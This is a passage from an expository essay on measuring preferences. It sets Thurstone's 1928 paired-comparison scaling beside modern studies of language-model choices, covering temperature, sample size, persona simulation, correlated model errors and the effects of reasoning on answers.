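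The comparison needs two adjustments, with opposite effects. First, the difference between two repeats includes the noise of both answers, while the gap between a prediction and an observation includes the noise of only one. A perfect theory would therefore miss by about .013 (.019 divided by the square root of 2), and the law's error was more than twice that. Second, the same 239 students answered both times, so the repeats don't measure how much the results depend on which students were sampled. Two separate groups of 239 from an evenly divided student body would typically differ by three or four percentage points.

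Thurstone also examined the errors for each nationality. The largest average error was .06, for "Jew", twice the overall average. He pointed out that 15 percent of the students were Jewish and that prejudice against Jews was common among the rest. He thought opinions of Jews probably did not follow a bell curve and might even have two peaks. Even if they had only one, he thought they were probably more spread out than opinions of other groups.

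Divided opinion among students can distort the scale. Suppose 15 percent of students always choose a certain nationality, while the other 85 percent rank it level with the least popular one. Students would then choose it over the least popular nationality about 58 percent of the time, so Case V would place it near the bottom of the scale. The law would predict that almost nobody chooses it over the most popular nationality, yet 15 percent do. Averaging the errors separately for each nationality would reveal this failure, which an average over all 210 pairs would dilute.

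In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone conceded that a group's preferences almost certainly do not follow a bell curve for some things, such as artichokes or oysters. He was by then working on a method that assumes only that each person's own repeated judgments follow a bell curve. The researcher builds the scale from these repetitions and can then find out whether opinions in the group have one peak or two. Thurstone thought it ordinarily impractical to collect many judgments from each person. This is easy with a language model, although the repetitions come from only one respondent.

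Thurstone wrote that the scale represented the attitudes of the particular group he studied and that the rankings would vary between groups. To compare two groups, he proposed making a separate scale for each and correlating the two. The repetitions of the crimes study support his caution. Trynes reports, for instance, that women judged crimes against property and against the person as relatively more serious than men did.

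### Does a narrow range mean tolerance?

Thurstone suggested that the spread of a scale could measure tolerance. If another group's scale covered only three units instead of six, he wrote, that group would be "more international in its attitudes". He reasoned that people who don't care about nationality will split almost evenly on every pair, which places all the nationalities close together on the scale.

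But two opposed factions also produce an even split, so a bitterly divided group could appear tolerant. Thurstone came close to saying this when he wrote that a wide range indicates preferences that are both strong and "rather uniform".

Careless answers also narrow the scale. Suppose 98 percent of attentive students prefer A to B, which corresponds to a distance of 2.9 units. If a fifth of the class underlines at random, the overall proportion falls to 88 percent and the distance to 1.7 units. The scale shrinks by about 40 percent even though the attentive students are as prejudiced as before.

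Thurstone found a similar narrowing a few years later, in a 1931 study that Linacre (2002) describes in *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF*. In Mendota, Illinois, 240 children compared thirteen kinds of delinquent and said which should be punished more severely. About a week later they watched a film about a gambler and made the comparisons again. The second scale was .95 times as wide as the first, which was attributed to boredom or indifference. Thurstone stretched the second scale to match the first before looking for the film's effect, and found a clear shift in the position of "gambler". In the earlier study a narrower range had been interpreted as tolerance, but the range alone could not show whether the interpretation was right in either study.

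Hidden repeats can help explain an evenly split pair if the researcher compares each person's two answers. Members of two opposed factions will give the same answers again, while people who have no preference or aren't paying attention will switch about half the time. To separate the indifferent from the inattentive, the researcher can add questions with obvious answers, such as "cheating or murder", Thurstone's example on his crimes questionnaire.

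For the nationality study, Thurstone reported only how much the group's proportions changed between repeats, but this is enough to rule out purely random answers. If all 239 students had tossed a coin both times, the two proportions would have differed by about 3.7 percentage points on average, and the observed difference was about half that.

### Twenty million questions about places

Researchers at Oxford and the University of Kentucky recently put similar questions to a language model on a much larger scale. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT based on 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The queries compared countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods on 311 questions, such as which is safer, which has better bread and which has smarter people. The instructions required the model to pick one of the two places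 and answer with only its name.

The model ranked France first for bread, and Costa Rica best and North Korea worst for "vibes". It ranked high-income countries near the top for "smarter" and put most African countries in the lowest group. When asked where people were more beautiful, it favoured richer and whiter neighbourhoods in New York, London and Rio de Janeiro.

For countries, the design closely resembles Thurstone's, although it omits the check he relied on most.

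| Safeguard | Thurstone, 1928 | Kerche and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 210 pairs | 19,306 pairs of countries per question |
| Both orders | No | Yes |
| Repeated questions | 21 scattered pairs | Same answer 97% of the time |
| Predicted against observed proportions | Average error of .030 | No fitted scale |
| Problems examined item by item | Errors for each nationality | Ties and refusals for each topic |

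Kerche and colleagues gave a place one point if the model chose it over another in both orders, took a point away if the model chose it in neither, and gave no points for a split. They then ranked the places by total points. Thurstone also began by ranking the nationalities on their total proportions, but then calculated distances and used them to predict the whole table. Without that step, even inconsistent answers produce a ranking. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three places get the same score and look tied. Kerche and colleagues did test whether the model's choices were transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. They found that the choices were not transitive and took this as a reason to ask about every pair.

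The low temperature may explain much of the 97 percent figure for repeated questions. Kerche and colleagues set it to 0.1, which makes answers nearly deterministic. If they used that setting for the repeats and the model had only two possible answers, a pair that splits 60 to 40 at temperature 1 would give the same answer twice about 97 percent of the time. The figure is therefore compatible with weak preferences on every pair.

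Thurstone scattered his repeated questions because students might remember their earlier answers. A model can likewise read and copy its earlier answers if a researcher asks many questions in one conversation. It can't do so when each question is in a separate conversation, so an exact repeat doesn't serve the same purpose as Thurstone's hidden ones. With separate conversations, a better test is to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the two places. About 16 percent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, so changing the order may disturb the answers considerably more than repeating the question does.

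A narrow range can also result from ties and refusals rather than tolerance. In preliminary tests, the model always chose the first-named country for some questions. Every pair then ends in a tie, every country scores zero, and the model would be perfectly tolerant by Thurstone's index. Refusals were most common for insulting comparisons, such as which people are uglier, lazier or more stupid, and least common for topics such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect this is because human raters rewarded polite and harmless answers during training. If so, the lack of clear rankings on the insulting questions shows that the model has learned not to answer them, not that it regards all countries as equal.

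Thurstone's group of students has no direct counterpart here, because twenty million queries to one model all go to a single respondent. Adding more queries does not make the sample more representative. Kerche and colleagues also asked both GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o which country is friendlier to LGBTQ+ people, and the two models' choices differed only 3 percent of the time. But two related models from one company are too few and too similar to serve as a population.

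The people who wrote the model's training text are the closest candidate for the group. Kerche and colleagues suggest that the model condenses many different sources into a single typical view, which they call averaging bias. The University of Oxford's announcement of the audit, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), went further, stating that the model's answers reflect biases in its data. That explanation is reasonable, but the researchers inferred it from the rankings and did not examine the training text.

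Even if the explanation is right, the answers do not show how the writers were divided. If 60 percent of them favour one country, and the model's probabilities at temperature 1 match this exactly, the model will choose that country 98 percent of the time at temperature 0.1. Thurstone's table, by contrast, would have shown a 60–40 division among his students.

Thurstone could describe his group by religion and family background. For a language model, the equivalent description would cover the model version, the date, the language, the exact prompt and the temperature. The prompt matters because a model's ranking of countries can change with the kind of text a user asks it to write. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only in English and that OpenAI continually changes its models. Thurstone's proposal for comparing two groups could be applied to these conditions by building a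 separate scale for each language or prompt and correlating the scales.

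## Who the respondents are when one model answers many times

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate. If 80 percent of 250 students prefer one option to another, and they answer independently, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 250), or 2.5 percentage points. Suppose instead that the students sat in five groups of 50 and everyone in a group copied one member's answer. If four groups chose the first option, the formula would still give 2.5 points, even though the survey contained only five independent answers.

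Independence also means that mistakes, such as a student misreading a question or underlining the wrong word, average out in a large group as long as they don't all lean the same way. And because respondents have their own tastes, a researcher can estimate both the average taste and how much tastes vary.

### When a pooled scale describes nobody

Suppose 100 people compare three curries. Sixty always prefer hot to medium and medium to mild, and forty always prefer the reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. Thurstone's Case V, fitted to these proportions, places neighboring curries about a quarter of a unit apart and predicts splits of 57, 57 and 63 percent. These predictions are off by about three points per pair, which was also the average error of Thurstone's nationality scale. Despite this apparently reasonable fit, the scale wrongly implies that people hardly care how hot their curry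 is, when all 100 have a consistent preference.

Something similar happens with real data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with three rankings to the answers. The first, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59 percent of the comparisons. The second, which protects doctors and executives at the expense of both, accounted for 26 percent, and the third for the remaining 15 percent. A single scale fitted to all the comparisons hides the second ranking almost entirely.

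Multinomial logit gives everyone the same weights for attributes such as cost and waiting time, which Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, criticises as "insufficiently heterogeneous". Economists have other models that let the weights differ between people. Mixed logit lets them vary from person to person, often along a bell curve, and estimates the curve's centre and spread. A latent class model represents the population as a few groups with different weights, and estimates each group's weights and size.

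Both models work best when each person answers several questions. If one traveller picks the cheap, slow train in nine questions out of ten and another picks the fast one in nine out of ten, they have different tastes. If both switch back and forth, they may be undecided. With only one answer from each person, a researcher can't tell these cases apart. However, *Flexibility without foresight* (2025) reports little evidence that models of this kind predict choices better than simpler ones.

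### What one draw represents

When a model answers the same prompt twenty times, the answers are all samples from one fixed distribution, because the prompt and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) do not change. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2025) accepts that these answers may be independent of one another once the prompt is fixed. But they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are, and Lin warns that a researcher who treats them as separate participants overstates the sample size and understates the uncertainty.

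Drawing more answers from one prompt gives a better estimate of the probability that the model answers "A" to that exact prompt. The answers differ mainly because the program samples tokens at random. The closest human counterpart is the single observer in Thurstone's Case I, but that person may be tired one day and cheerful another, so the repeated judgments cover a range of conditions.

The difference matters most for contested questions. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, 23 experts rated principles for the use of AI in teaching. They split over the emotional side of learning, with about 45 percent thinking AI could improve the atmosphere for learning and about 55 percent having fundamental concerns. The study's 102,960 draws from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cannot show a split between respondents, because they all come from one respondent.

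Chawla and colleagues argue that a single model may contain several respondents. They describe it as a "parliament of thoughts" that has absorbed the conflicting values of millions of authors. When they applied their method to seven models' answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

However, the same method finds several rankings even when the question doesn't involve values. When DeepSeek-R1 compared the populations of 50 American cities, Denver came third in one ranking and forty-first in another. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that their method can't fully separate multiple rankings from correlated noise.

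Correlated answers to different questions would be better evidence for lasting camps. In the curry example, anyone who prefers hot to medium also prefers medium to mild. Chawla's method can't use such correlations, because it assumes that the model picks a ranking afresh for every comparison. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get certain knowledge questions right or wrong together. Within one model, Ali detected no such correlations when every answer was an independent draw, as one would expect. They appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A researcher fitting a mixed logit to separate draws therefore has no persistent individuals to model.

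### Why the prompt is the unit to count

A researcher usually wants to know whether a model prefers A to B in general, not only under one phrasing. Suppose that, averaged over equally good wordings, a model chooses A 80 percent of the time, and that this rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between wordings. The standard error then has two parts:

(standard error)² = 0.15² / (number of wordings) + 0.1375 / (total number of draws).

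An answer that is "A" 80 percent of the time has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Differences between wordings account for 0.15² = 0.0225 of that, and the remaining 0.1375 is the average variance of the answers within one wording.

| Design | Textbook standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 20 draws | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1 wording, 2,000 draws | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10 wordings, 2 draws each | 0.09 | 0.10 |
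| 20 wordings, 1 draw each | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Taking a hundred times as many draws with one wording reduces the true error only from 0.17 to 0.15, while the textbook figure falls to 0.01. The researcher is then almost certain of a number that is typically 15 points off. Spreading the original twenty draws over ten wordings reduces the error to 0.10 without requiring more draws. With one draw from each of twenty wordings, the textbook formula is correct again, because each draw has its own wording, just as each student had their own taste.

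The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the same idea as an effective sample size. If n answers come from one cluster and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, they are worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent answers. In the example, ρ is 0.0225/0.16, or 0.14. Twenty draws from one wording are therefore worth about five draws from separate wordings, and 2,000 are worth about seven. The maximum for any number of draws is 1/ρ, or 7.1.

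The ceiling can be much lower. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code-writing test. At those values, unlimited reruns of one task give as much information as 1.1 to 1.7 independent results.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the formula to cover test items, temperatures and models. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety data, where language models judged whether responses were safe, the choice of judge contributed 44 percent of the variance, while wording on its own contributed less than 0.5 percent. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which sources of error matter before spending the budget.

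In preference studies, the wording of the outcomes needs as much attention as that of the question. Mazeika and colleagues wrote one description for each outcome. If a description sounds grim, the model can become less likely to choose that outcome in every comparison, and sampling more answers won't correct this. To include this error in the error bars, a researcher could describe each outcome in several ways and resample the descriptions instead of the answers.

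If the researcher cares about only one prompt, such as the fixed instructions of a product, wording is not a source of error, and 2,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.01. One draw per wording is enough to estimate an average over wordings, but not to compare one wording with another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with a single draw per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

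### What separate sessions gain

In a long survey, fatigue, practice and memories of earlier answers can affect people's responses. Language models have a clear advantage here, because a researcher can rule out these effects by asking every question in a new session.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, show that a model's ratings can change substantially when it sees its earlier ones. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. When each sum had its own prompt, a tenfold increase raised the ratings of OpenAI's gpt-5-nano by a factor of only about 1.5. When the prompt also listed the model's earlier ratings, the same increase raised them by a factor of two to three. The runs with earlier ratings listed also diverged from one another. In some, the ratings were almost proportional to the money, while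 in others nearly every win received the same rating.

Separate sessions thus remove an influence on the answers. They do not show which set of answers is more typical of the model, because in ordinary use it often responds after a long conversation.

### Personas and simulated participants

Some researchers try to create a population by giving the model personas, descriptions of people whose answers it should imitate. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested this on 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They turned 31 facts about each person's country, circumstances and values into a persona. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as that person, and compared the models' answers with the person's own.

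They divided the variance of the human answers into the part that the 31 facts predict and the rest. The table gives both parts as fractions of the total.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from it | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

People with the same profile still disagree about a great deal, but the simulated respondents mostly give the answer typical of their profile. The correlation between their answers and those of the real person was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Asking the models again did not reproduce the missing individual differences, because variation between runs was only 12 percent of the unpredictable variation among people. Some of that human variation comes from careless answering, but the gap remained even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that the human answers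 were only half reliable.

On whether children should learn obedience, the personas alone produced more variation in the simulated answers than the survey found among people. The models relied heavily on persona facts that were close in meaning to the question. A persona's concern for nature supplied 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25 percent for people. On other questions, whole groups almost disappeared from the simulated answers. About 20 percent of the real respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1 percent of the simulated ones.

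A mixed logit fitted to such data would overstate how much of the variation in taste the listed attributes explain. Suchecki and Florès still consider personas useful for comparing broad segments of a population. In a study of the model's own values, however, a persona changes the question to how somebody else would answer.

Other researchers run the same model many times and call each run a participant. Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 "LLM-participants" per model and condition, each with its own random seed, which determined the sums of money and their order. The 30 runs are, in effect, one respondent answering 30 versions of a questionnaire. Marks and Vollberg state that their confidence intervals describe one configuration of one model, not a population of people or models.

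Treating such runs as people distorts other statistics too. Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation between participants, so if simulated participants barely differ, even a trivial effect looks very large. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which simulated 14 studies, found such inflated effects at low temperatures. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample sizes by counting independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, instead of individual answers.

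Simulated crowds also lack the wisdom of crowds, the effect in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. This effect depends on independent errors that cancel out. Lin attributes the failure of one such simulation to the model behaving as a single body of knowledge.

### Different models as a panel

Using several models adds variety, but less than you would expect from the number of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Overlapping training text is a plausible cause, but Kim and colleagues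 did not measure it directly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to the judgments of nine models from seven developers on how one sentence relates to another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would count as only 2.6. On a task that asked which of two chatbot responses was better, the nine counted as 2.0. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Human annotators also share errors, but less, and Kohli estimates that ten of them are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of language task.

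The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different developers helps. Kohli found error correlations of about 0.44 within a family of models and 0.39 across families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, reports a larger difference, 0.53 against 0.34. In that study, a new family added more information than a new prompt, but the 21 combinations were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

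All these figures come from tasks with an accepted answer, and they may not carry over to preferences. If nearly everyone prefers peace to war, their agreement does not mean that they copied one another. Models can also differ sharply on values, even within a family. Chawla and colleagues found that the Moral Machine rankings of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B correlated at only 0.06.

Even if models' preferences were only weakly correlated, it would be unclear what population a panel of models represents. Thurstone's 239 undergraduates could, with some caution, represent similar students. A panel of nine commercial models consists of whatever a few companies were selling at the time, and a company with three models on the list counts three times. An average over these models, with a standard error calculated as if they were people, doesn't describe any obvious group. Reporting each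 model separately, with error bars calculated from several wordings, is more informative.

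## Where the randomness in the answers comes from

The random utility model uses the same random term for a language model that answers "A" in fifteen draws and "B" in five as for a person who can't quite decide. But their answers vary for different reasons, and those reasons determine what a researcher can learn by repeating the question.

### Three sources of noise

Thurstone attributed the randomness in a person's answers to fluctuations in their impressions of the options. When many people answer, differences between them add to the variation. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), which applies Thurstone's Case V to the placement of labels beside points on a map, uses a single bell curve for both kinds of variation.

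For McFadden, the noise consists of what the analyst doesn't know. A commuter who takes the train on Monday and drives on Tuesday may have had heavy shopping to carry on Tuesday, but the survey recorded only cost and travel time. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* describes the error term as unobserved attributes of the choices and the individuals. Asking about shopping as well would reduce McFadden's noise but not Thurstone's.

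When a language model answers with a single token, the noise comes from the random-number generator used to sample that token after the model has computed its logits. The model's evaluation of the options is therefore the same for every draw.

A different kind of noise appears when a researcher tries to explain the scores. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and fitted a formula that values a portfolio by its expected return and risk. For the seven models with public weights, the formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the gap between the scores of "A" and "B". The rest comes from whatever the formula omits, so it resembles McFadden's error term. It can't be sampling noise, because Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly rather than sampling answers.

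### From Gumbel noise to the logit formula

As before, the option with the highest total V(i) + e(i) wins. Suppose the random terms e(i) are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

To find out how often each option wins, replace every total by T = exp(−total). This reverses the order, so the option with the smallest T now wins. The chance that T(i) is greater than some number t is

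P(T(i) > t) = exp(−t · exp(V(i))).

The same formula describes how long one waits for an event that happens at random at a constant rate of exp(V(i)). The choice therefore works like a bus stop at which several lines arrive at random and the passenger takes the first bus. If line A averages three buses an hour and line B averages one, the first bus is an A three times out of four. In general, the chance that a line comes first is its share of all the buses:

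P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [sum of exp(V(j)) over all options j].

This is the multinomial logit. In the version in McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), V(i) is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, such as w₁ × cost + w₂ × travel time.

The rule that turns a language model's scores u into probabilities at temperature τ is called softmax:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / [sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over all tokens j].

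This is the same formula with V(i) = u(i)/τ. Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as multiplying the noise by τ, because u(i)/τ + e(i) and u(i) + τe(i) put the tokens in the same order. Temperature is therefore the scale of the noise, as Buchanan and Foster proved. The program doesn't need to generate Gumbel noise, since drawing from the softmax probabilities gives the same frequencies.

The equivalence holds only if the program can draw every token. Many services have a setting called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.95 would answer "A" every time. Buchanan and Foster set the threshold to 1, which discards nothing.

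### How temperature makes a model look more or less decided

This example again uses the model whose score for "A" is 1 point higher than its score for "B". The last column shows the gap an analyst would infer from the answers by wrongly assuming a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Share of "A" | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 10 |
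| 0 | 100% | infinite |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. Conversely, a model with a gap of 0.1 would answer "A" 73 percent of the time at temperature 0.1, just as the model in the table does at temperature 1. The average confidence that Mazeika and colleagues report for each model therefore applies to that model at temperature 1, and a lower temperature would probably have raised it.

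*How AI Systems Think About Education* also uses temperature 1, on the grounds that it captures the model's natural variability. This choice has some merit, because the program then uses the probabilities exactly as the model computes them. But it is still a convention, and people have no equivalent setting.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for two models and found that the fitted means correlated at more than 0.99 across settings. This suggests that the relative positions of the outcomes hardly depend on temperature. But doubling every mean at one setting would leave the correlation unchanged, so it can't show whether the models' choices were equally consistent at each setting.

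Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and asked about each pair twenty times, ten in each order. A model that answers directly gives the same answer to all ten repeats in a given order, so its win rate for a pair will almost always be 0, 50 or 100 percent. This suits their purpose of checking whether an improved version of an outcome ever does worse than the original, because random sampling would not be the cause if it did. But these win rates are not choice probabilities, and Thurstone's law could not turn them into distances.

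### Reading the scores or counting the answers

If a model's weights are public, a researcher can run a prompt once and directly read the gap between the model's scores for "A" and "B". Sampling more answers to the same prompt adds no information, because the scores already determine how often each answer would appear. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* makes 12,500 comparisons this way.

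With a closed model, the researcher usually has to estimate the gap from sampled answers. If the true share of "A" answers is 73 percent, twenty draws give an estimated gap of about 1, with a standard error of about 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes roughly 500 draws. If the true gap is 5, the same precision takes about 15,000 draws, and a batch of twenty will usually contain no "B". Buchanan and Foster sampled 20 to 50 answers per question from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Google's interface returned the probabilities of the first token, so one query was enough for many of their tests.

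The scores can also be used to correct for a model's bias towards one letter. Suppose GPT-4o has a bias of 2 points towards "A" and prefers a car to a sum of money by 0.3 points. The gap in favour of "A" is 2.3 when the car is option A and 1.7 when the money is. Half the difference between these gaps is 0.3, which is the preference without the bias. Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to every pair.

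At temperature 1 the model would choose the car 91 percent of the time in the first order and 15 percent in the second, so pooling the answers from both orders would give 53 percent. That corresponds to a gap of 0.13, less than half the real one. Pooling therefore makes preferences look weaker wherever the letter bias is strong. With enough draws, a researcher can avoid this for closed models too, by converting each order's share into a gap before averaging.

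Evidence suggests that the probabilities carry useful information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared four language models' judgments of written responses with human judgments. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging all possible judgments, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely one, partly because the most likely judgment often produces ties and misses slight preferences.

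### The scale parameter

Economists estimate the weight a commuter gives to each attribute of a trip from the commuter's choices. They can't look up how noisy those choices are, as they could look up a language model's temperature setting, so they can estimate only each weight divided by the size of the noise. The scale parameter is the factor that multiplies the true weight to give this estimate.

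Suppose two surveys of commuters produce these weights:

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra pound of fare | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Each extra minute of travel | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The second group's weights on fares and time are both half as large as the first group's, but in both surveys a minute carries a quarter of the weight of a pound, so it is worth 25 pence. The simplest explanation is that the second group made the same trade-offs with twice as much noise, perhaps because the questionnaire was longer or more confusing. Ratios of weights within each survey can safely be compared between surveys because the scale cancels out, but the weights themselves can't.

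In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for such cases. The researcher fits the two data sets separately, then fits them together, using the same weights for both and a scale factor that multiplies all the weights of the second set. If the joint fit is about as good as the separate ones, a difference in noise is enough to explain the results. If it is clearly worse, the groups also have different tastes. The same problem arises within a single survey when some respondents answer more randomly than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* compares several ways of handling this on ten data sets, and its results favour allowing for differences in scale.

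Buchanan and Foster estimated the scale for each of their twelve models. They defined a portfolio's value as its expected return, in percentage points, minus a penalty for risk. The scale is how much the logit gap grows when the difference in value grows by one percentage point. It ranged from 0.039 to 1.482, even though every model did the same task at a temperature of 1.

One of their sample questions offers a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and one with an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. The last column below shows the result of applying their fitted formula to this question, ignoring any letter bias.

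| Model | Scale | Risk aversion | Share choosing 12% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 82% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 | 99.95% |

All five models prefer the second portfolio. A model's share depends on both how much better it rates that portfolio and its scale, meaning how strongly any such difference moves its scores. By their shares, the smaller Llama is almost indifferent and Gemma is certain. Most of this contrast comes from the scale, because the difference in value between the portfolios is only about 1.6 times as large for Gemma as for Llama.

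Risk aversion is a ratio of two weights, so the scale cancels out and the column can be compared across models. Llama 3.1 8B is about twice as averse to risk as Gemma.

Buchanan and Foster also showed that a researcher can set the scale without changing the intended preference. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same very low risk aversion, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4, and then measured scales of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

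A high scale is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference. Ordinary training could also produce a high scale. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that when most users prefer one response, common training methods tend to make a model produce it almost every time. Such a model appears certain even on a question that divides its users. A model's scale can also change with the format of the question. When Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios in a compact list instead of full sentences, the scale of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.039 to 0.020.

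### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a passage of reasoning before they answer. The program draws every token of that passage at random, and the answer depends on what the passage contains. The probability of answering "A" is then an average over all the passages r that the model might write:

P(A) = sum over r of P(r) × P(A given r).

The second factor is often close to 0 or 1, because the answer is practically settled by the end of the passage. Wang and colleagues measured this when GPT-4o judged which of two responses was better, using a spread that is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On one set of test questions, the average spread was 0.065 when GPT-4o answered directly and 0.002 when it explained its reasoning first. The answer may still be random, since a second passage might have led to the opposite answer with equal certainty.

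This certainty does not reflect the strength of a preference. In an experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that process both images and text reasoned about a question and answered it several times in one conversation. After a single round, the probability of the answer rose to nearly 100 percent, because the earlier reasoning and answer were still in the prompt. On one set of questions about images, the models tended to be more confident when the reasoning had mentioned the answer more often, even if the answer was wrong.

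Researchers with access to the weights therefore can't read P(A) from the scores at the end of one passage, because those scores measure only how firmly that passage points to an answer. They have to sample many passages and count the answers, as they would with a closed model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a single passage is not enough to study how a model decides. They keep the beginning of a passage, let the model rewrite the rest many times, and look at how the outcomes vary. If the answer is the same in every version, it was already settled by the end of the part they kept.

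Only some of the random tokens matter. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, 2026) found that a passage typically contains a few consequential decisions, such as which method of proof to try, and that rewriting from a random point usually changes only details. The timing of these decisions varies widely. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the final answer tends to emerge abruptly, often after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in one version of Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 percent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

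In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) found that a model's choice settled much later in a task that is closer to a choice between options. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model played 250 games in which it repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or defect. They measured the probability of each move after every sentence of reasoning, and these probabilities typically settled only after 98 percent of the text. The model's belief about the opponent's strategy settled earlier, after 29 to 88 percent depending on the opponent. The model also became more confident in its belief over the course of a game, whether or not the belief was correct.

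When a model reasons before answering, a few random choices in its reasoning can decide the answer. Their effect is not equivalent to Gumbel noise around a fixed value, and temperature no longer has a simple effect. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts its reasoning with cost 40 percent of the time, safety 30 percent and fairness 30 percent. It always chooses B after starting with cost and A after starting with safety or fairness, so it chooses A 60 percent of the time. At temperature 0, it always starts with cost, the most likely opening, and therefore always chooses B. Lowering the temperature can thus reverse the preference of a model that reasons first, whereas it only exaggerates the preference of a model that answers with one token.

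Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio task with four models that explained their reasoning before choosing. The letter bias in the table is the number of points by which the model favours "A", and negative numbers mean a bias towards "B".

| Model | Scale, direct | Scale, reasoning | Letter bias, direct | Letter bias, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
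| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

Reasoning raised the scale for all four models, so their choices looked less random. The letter bias also grew. Given two equally good portfolios, Llama would answer "A" 93 percent of the time after reasoning (a bias of 2.63), compared with 54 percent when it answered directly. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40 percent for Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter for the other two, so reasoning changed the measured preferences as well as the noise.

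### What a separate spread for each outcome can mean

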